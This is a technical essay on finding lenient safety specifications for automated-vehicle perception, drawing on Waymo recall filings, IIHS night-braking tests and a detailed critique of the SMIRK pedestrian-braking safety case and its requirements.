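The school-bus recall concerns planning and prediction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm sometimes set off again too early. The cars had detected the bus, but Waymo had also programmed them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions, some cars calculated that they were blocking the bus and drove on.

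The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions, and it installed a fix in November 2025. As in Tempe, detecting the object was not enough, so a perfect score for detecting school buses would not have revealed the problem. Neither would a driving test that ended as soon as the car stopped. The car has to stay still until the lights are off and the arm has retracted, so the test must continue until then.

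The construction-zone recall covers both planning and perception errors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, which is a planning error, "and/or" failed to recognise the zone, which is a perception error.

The chronology helps a little to separate the two possible causes. In six events in Phoenix in April 2026, cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. This points to perception, although better map information about closures could also have prevented it. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The filing gives both possible causes for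 these events.

The first correction evidently did not cover every marker of a closed freeway lane. A test with ramp signs would have missed the failure with cones, and a test with cones alone might have missed it too if the cars entered the lane to avoid another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority, and slows the car when it "may be" in one. Slowing down before the system is certain makes a late or doubtful detection less dangerous, so an imperfect detector can still be useful.

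A third recall, over flooded roads, involved a planning problem. On faster roads, a car could detect that a lane might be too flooded to cross, yet slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Three causes of the gaps

A test can miss a dangerous failure because nobody listed the road condition that causes it, because the test used too mild a version of that condition, or because the pass criterion was too weak. Correcting one of these problems does not fix the other two.

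Reflective clothing is the clearest example of a condition left out of testing. If every dummy wears the same dark clothes, more runs or higher speeds will not show how a car reacts to reflective strips, so the test also needs a dummy in reflective clothing. Adding this condition is fairly cheap, since laboratories already have the dummy and the track.

A test can include darkness but give it too little weight or make the dark runs too easy. IIHS found that pedestrian automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Kidd and Spivey report that nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness. If a test has equal numbers of day and night runs, a car that avoids the dummy in every day run and no night run scores 50%, even though only about a quarter of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the conditions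 where it works.

"Night" also covers very different amounts of light. Carrier Management reports that IIHS had rated the CR-V "advanced" in its earlier night tests. In Kidd and Spivey's tests without street lighting, the same model did not slow for the dummy in black with low beams, but cut its speed by 40% with high beams. The two sets of tests may have differed in other ways, so the headlights may not explain the rating. Still, a specification has to state which headlights are on and how much light falls on the pedestrian, or the manufacturer can meet it under the easiest conditions that count as night.

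A test with a weak pass criterion can miss a failure even when it includes the right condition at full strength. Under FMVSS 127, a car at 90 mph passes if it brakes, even if it can't avoid the crash. Similarly, an alert one second before impact would meet the criterion "alerts the driver", and a robotaxi that stops only briefly for a school bus would meet the criterion "stops for the bus". Running more tests in fog or with more buses would add more passes. Engineers have to define success by what keeps people safe, such as a warning early enough for the driver to stop, or a car that stays still until the children have crossed.

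One system can have several of these faults. The public documents don't show how Tesla tested its software for poor visibility, so the crashes might come from dust that the tests left out, glare that was milder in the tests than on the road, or a warning with no time limit. NHTSA has asked about the conditions FSD cannot recognise, its performance at stated severities, and the time drivers have to respond, which covers all three possibilities.

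## How can a specification be checked for leniency before anyone relies on it?

Crashes, recalls and a special study exposed the gaps described in the last section. Engineers could have found many of them earlier, on paper, by asking which bad systems would meet the specification. Few manufacturers publish their requirements in enough detail for outsiders to try this, but one research project has published everything.

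### SMIRK's requirements and results

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents its complete safety case and shares the code and data. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as a set of patterns for safety arguments and a process for producing the evidence. AMLAS has six stages, from the scope of the argument to the finished system, which call for 34 documents, data sets and other items.

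SMIRK's radar first detects an object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If the network detects one, an anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects the detection if the two differ too much. If the detection is not rejected, the car brakes at full power.

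The operating domain is deliberately limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with the sun overhead, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. The simulator supplied all the images. Eight human figures each appear in 616 scenarios, and five grey shapes, such as cones and cubes, each appear in 20. The final tests used a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid, none of which appeared in training.

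The table shows four requirements and the results of those tests. A detection counts as correct if the overlap between the reported box and the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed detections within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
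| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK must also place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position and process 10 images a second. It met both requirements easily, and its largest position error was 12.8 centimetres.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the test accepted up to 3%. With the anomaly detector on, SMIRK's failure rate is more than twice the written limit.

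The limits have a weak basis. The 93% limit comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and many of the others come from a study of pedestrian detection at crossings. Salay and colleagues criticise that study for offering no general way to connect vehicle requirements to component requirements.

### Bad systems that would pass

A quick way to find a lenient clause is to invent a useless system and see whether it passes. If a sign classifier only has to keep its answer when the image changes slightly, a program that always answers "stop" meets the specification.

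A detector that filled every image with boxes of every size would meet SMIRK's limits on correct detections, misses, sequences and position, because one of the boxes would always fit the pedestrian. It would fail only the limit on false detections. Of the 158,066 test images within 80 metres, 5,880 show no pedestrian, so the detector would report false detections in at least 3.7% of the images, 37 times the limit.

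That limit is weaker than it looks, because it is an average over images that nearly all show a pedestrian. It allows 158 false detections. If they all fell on the images without a pedestrian, the detector would report a nonexistent pedestrian in 2.7% of those images. At that rate, if the radar picked out ten road signs, bins or turning cars a day, SMIRK would brake unnecessarily about every four days, even if it processed only one image of each object. Dividing the false detections by the number of images without pedestrians would fix this.

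The driving tests have a different loophole. They consist of 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a grey shape. The simulator gives all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, so a system that ignored the camera could probably pass every scenario by braking only for the pedestrian signature. It would still fail the image tests. Borg and colleagues list these simple signatures as a limitation.

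Engineers should also check whether the specification would pass systems that have already failed. The Mazda CX-5 in Kidd and Spivey's night tests slowed for the dummy in black clothing but still hit it at 28 km/h. SMIRK's domain excludes night, but that run would have met its pass criterion, which only requires the car to start braking.

One of SMIRK's tests shows the same weakness. The pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16.00 m/s. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s, and the run counted as a pass. No car could have stopped in time, but one that started braking at 6 m/s² after half a second would have slowed to about 12 m/s. The brakes evidently did almost nothing before the impact, which a limit on impact speed would have revealed.

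The sequence requirement has a gap too, because the failed sequences may all involve the same people. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 throughout the approach, and never misses anyone else, meets every limit in the table. The test accepted 3%, so the detector could miss three in 100. The shuttle's limit in the earlier example was one in a million, although SMIRK, unlike the shuttle, has a driver who can brake.

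### Clauses that are true automatically

Some clauses hold whatever the network does, like the vacuous certificates for clear conditions in the lane-keeping study. SMIRK's performance limits apply only to objects that the radar has already detected, so they don't cover a pedestrian the radar misses, and a car whose radar detects nothing meets all of them. The safety case covers only the camera part of SMIRK, so a requirement for the radar would belong in a separate argument. A real car would need either that argument or limits that apply to every pedestrian on the road, whether or not the radar detects them.

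Another clause requires the system to "perform as required in all situations" within the domain. It adds no limit, because "as required" refers to the other clauses.

The distances, by contrast, are reasonable. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so the 80-metre limit fits the radar's trigger. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 57 metres to stop.

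### Missing severities and hard cases

Checks can also miss failures at intermediate strengths of fog or rain, but SMIRK's domain contains only clear weather. The pedestrian's distance, angle and speed vary in steps of 10 metres, 20 degrees and 1 metre a second. But the car stood still while the simulator recorded the images, so the images don't show the effects of the car's movement.

The driving tests cover 25 of 2,430 possible combinations for pedestrians, and most are easy. The car travelled at 22 km/h or less in 13 of them and exceeded 60 km/h in only three, although SMIRK is meant for country roads. The team repeated every test with small random changes, giving 50 runs. Even if these were a random sample of real encounters, 50 passes would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, with 95% confidence.

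Another check is whether hard cases have been removed. One verification benchmark, for example, leaves out images with known counterexamples. SMIRK's team kept its hard pedestrian cases, the child and the construction worker, and saved them for the final tests. But the requirements exclude anyone sitting or lying on the road, and the only objects that could provoke false braking are grey shapes. The tests contain no deer, road signs or shadows because, as Borg and colleagues point out, nothing appears in the simulator unless somebody adds it.

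An average can also hide a high failure rate on rare, hard cases. Only 1,031 of the 208,884 test images show a pedestrian at the edge of the picture, where someone who runs into the road close to the car first appears. The complete system missed the pedestrian in 22% of those images.

The overall miss rate is 3.2%, but the system misses the construction worker more often than the 7% limit allows. Switching on the anomaly detector adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involve him. Each person appears in the same 616 scenarios, so about 29,000 images should show him within 50 metres, and the system therefore misses him in about 9% of them. Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group, but their miss rate at this distance is only 0.8%.

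The anomaly detector was trained on three adults in casual and business clothes, which probably explains why it rejects work clothes. On the road, the effect could exceed 9%, because SMIRK keeps ignoring an object once it has rejected it. Two of the cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests also failed with the kind of reflective strips that road workers wear. A specification should therefore apply the same limit to each group of people separately.

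### Leaving the assumed conditions

The last check is whether the vehicle can detect that it has left its domain. Borg and colleagues first gave the anomaly detector the whole image. It showed promise at recognising nightfall and heavy fog but could not distinguish grey shapes from people, so they now give it only the area around the reported pedestrian.

This change means that SMIRK can't detect fog that hides a pedestrian, because the anomaly detector never runs if the network detects nobody. The anomaly detector can only cancel braking. In the final tests, it removed 307 false detections within 80 metres and added 2,762 misses, nine for every false detection removed. Some of the detections counted as false were real children whose boxes fitted badly.

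### One requirement rewritten

Suppose SMIRK's makers want to use it on country roads by day and night, in rain and in traffic. The table shows the five-frame requirement rewritten for this wider domain. Numbers marked † are illustrative.

| Part | Rewritten requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Day, and night with low beams; dry and wet roads; other traffic; 10 to 73 km/h; groups of up to three people from either side, standing, sitting or lying, in any clothing |
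| Severity | Every level of rain up to 10 mm an hour†, every level of fog down to 80 m† visibility, and up to half† of the person hidden |
| Forbidden errors | Failing to report a person in the car's path, or moving towards it, before the car is within stopping distance; then losing that person for more than three† frames in a row; reporting a phantom in the car's path for more than one† frame |
| Failure rate | Late or lost detections in one approach in 10,000†, for each condition and each group of people; one phantom per 100,000 km† |
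| Assumptions | The brakes respond within 0.5 s† and reach 4 m/s²† on wet roads; a gap of three† frames does not release them; the car warns the driver when visibility falls below 80 m† |
| Evidence | 30,000† simulated approaches without a failure for each condition and group; comparison of the simulator with real recordings; track tests in conditions that an independent team draws at random; 300,000 km† of driving without a phantom |

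The speed range comes from the US braking rule. Its text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires pedestrian warnings above 10 and below 73 km/h. At 73 km/h, or 20.3 metres a second, the assumed braking gives a stopping distance of

20.3 × 0.5 + 20.3² / (2 × 4) ≈ 62 metres

In the thickest permitted fog, a person becomes visible at 80 metres, so the system has 18 metres, or about nine frames, to find them.

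Data already exist for the groups of people in the domain. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* describes 104 newer simulated sequences in which up to three people cross from one or both sides, but they would need night, rain and fog added.

The detector that fills images with boxes fails this version because it limits phantom detections, and a detector that misses one pedestrian in 100 exceeds the permitted rate a hundredfold. A miss now counts even when the radar detects nothing. A second requirement is still needed to limit impact speed when people step out closer than the stopping distance. It is also unclear who counts as "moving towards" the car's path, for example whether a child standing at the kerb does.

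### The cost of excessive strictness

Strict requirements can call for more evidence than track tests can provide. With 20 combinations of conditions and people, the rewritten requirement needs 600,000 simulated approaches. At ten seconds each, that is about 1,700 hours of simulated driving, which several computers could finish in weeks. On a test track, at five minutes each, 30,000 approaches for a single combination would take more than 100 days of nonstop testing. The evidence therefore has to come mostly from simulation, so the result can be no more reliable than the simulator.

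Reducing missed detections can cause more false braking. In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rate missing a pedestrian as more severe than false braking, but the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian. They judge that the driver would have no chance to counteract false braking, which can also be fatal. If developers lower the network's confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian, they protect some people in front of the car but endanger others behind it. When no available detector can meet the limits on both missed pedestrians and false braking, lowering the car's speed or adding another sensor is better than relaxing either limit.

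Requiring proofs can make a system worse. AMLAS accepts either testing or formal verification, and Borg and colleagues chose testing because it is much more mature for networks like theirs. SMIRK's images have more than 130 times as many pixels as those in the YOLO verification benchmark, so the team would probably have had to shrink them to get a proof. That could have made detection worse, since the system already misses 24% of children beyond 80 metres, where they cover only a few pixels. Engineers should prove what they can, such as the absence of failures between two tested levels of fog, and test the rest rather than weaken a clause to make it provable.

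### When a narrower domain is legitimate

Manufacturers can reply, with good reason, that they don't have to operate in fog or at night and that a narrower domain makes a strict specification achievable. Borg and colleagues chose ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case at all, and RISE, the Swedish research institute behind SMIRK, states that nobody may use the software in a real vehicle. The shuttle's makers could similarly start with dry daylight and add rain once they have evidence for it.

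The argument works only if the vehicle stays inside the domain, so each limit needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the perception system being checked. A speedometer can measure whether the car is within the 70 km/h limit, and a light sensor can detect dusk. But SMIRK's domain also assumes one upright pedestrian who keeps a constant speed. Only the perception system could notice a second person, and if it misses that person, the car doesn't detect that it has left the domain. Limits like this make the specification easier to meet without keeping anyone safe, because the manufacturer can't control what pedestrians do.

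The shuttle also has to react before it crosses the limit. At 25 mph on a wet road, it needs 37 metres to stop. If it slows only when visibility has fallen to 40 metres, it has 3 metres to spare, which it covers in about a quarter of a second. In fog that thickens quickly, it should start to slow much sooner.

### Monitoring and revision after failures

Newer monitoring designs respond to an anomaly more sensibly than SMIRK does. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes a perception system with two monitors. One compares the outputs of several different networks and excludes any that deviate too far from the others. The other looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the vehicle switches to a simpler method that groups lidar points and classifies them by fixed size and shape rules. If the problem is too serious, the vehicle makes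 an emergency stop or alerts a human operator in a control centre.

With this design, a construction worker in unfamiliar clothes would trigger the switch to lidar, which doesn't depend on what people wear. In SMIRK, the same anomaly cancels the braking. Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a vehicle. However, if all the networks miss the same person, their outputs agree and the comparison raises no alarm. Fixed rules about size and shape may also fail for someone lying down or in a wheelchair.

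A monitor also needs a specification, and the same checks apply to it. A monitor that always raises an alarm would detect every departure from the domain, but the shuttle would never move. At ten frames a second, a false alarm in 0.1% of frames would mean 288 false alarms in an eight-hour day. A monitor that warns too late is just as useless, as the Tesla crashes in poor visibility showed.

When either monitor raises an alarm, the system also records the scene so that developers can retrain the networks. Recording everything is impractical because the sensors in one of the group's projects produce about 33 gigabytes per kilometre. But if every network misses a pedestrian, there may be no alarm and therefore no recording. Developers therefore also need recordings of hard braking, passenger complaints and a random sample of ordinary driving.

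Under ISO 21448, developers who discover a hazardous scenario with an unacceptable risk have to change the system and update its requirements. Retraining alone would leave the specification uncorrected. After Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, a requirement to stop for the bus would also need a rule for when the car may set off again. Before relying on that rule, engineers should test the old software, which set off too early, against it. If that software passes, the rule is still too lenient.

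The new clause also has to cover more than the scene where the failure occurred. Waymo's cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp, and a month later other cars drove between cones. If the clause written after the first incident had covered every marker that can close a lane, it would have included the cones. Engineers could have written it from the highway authority's list.
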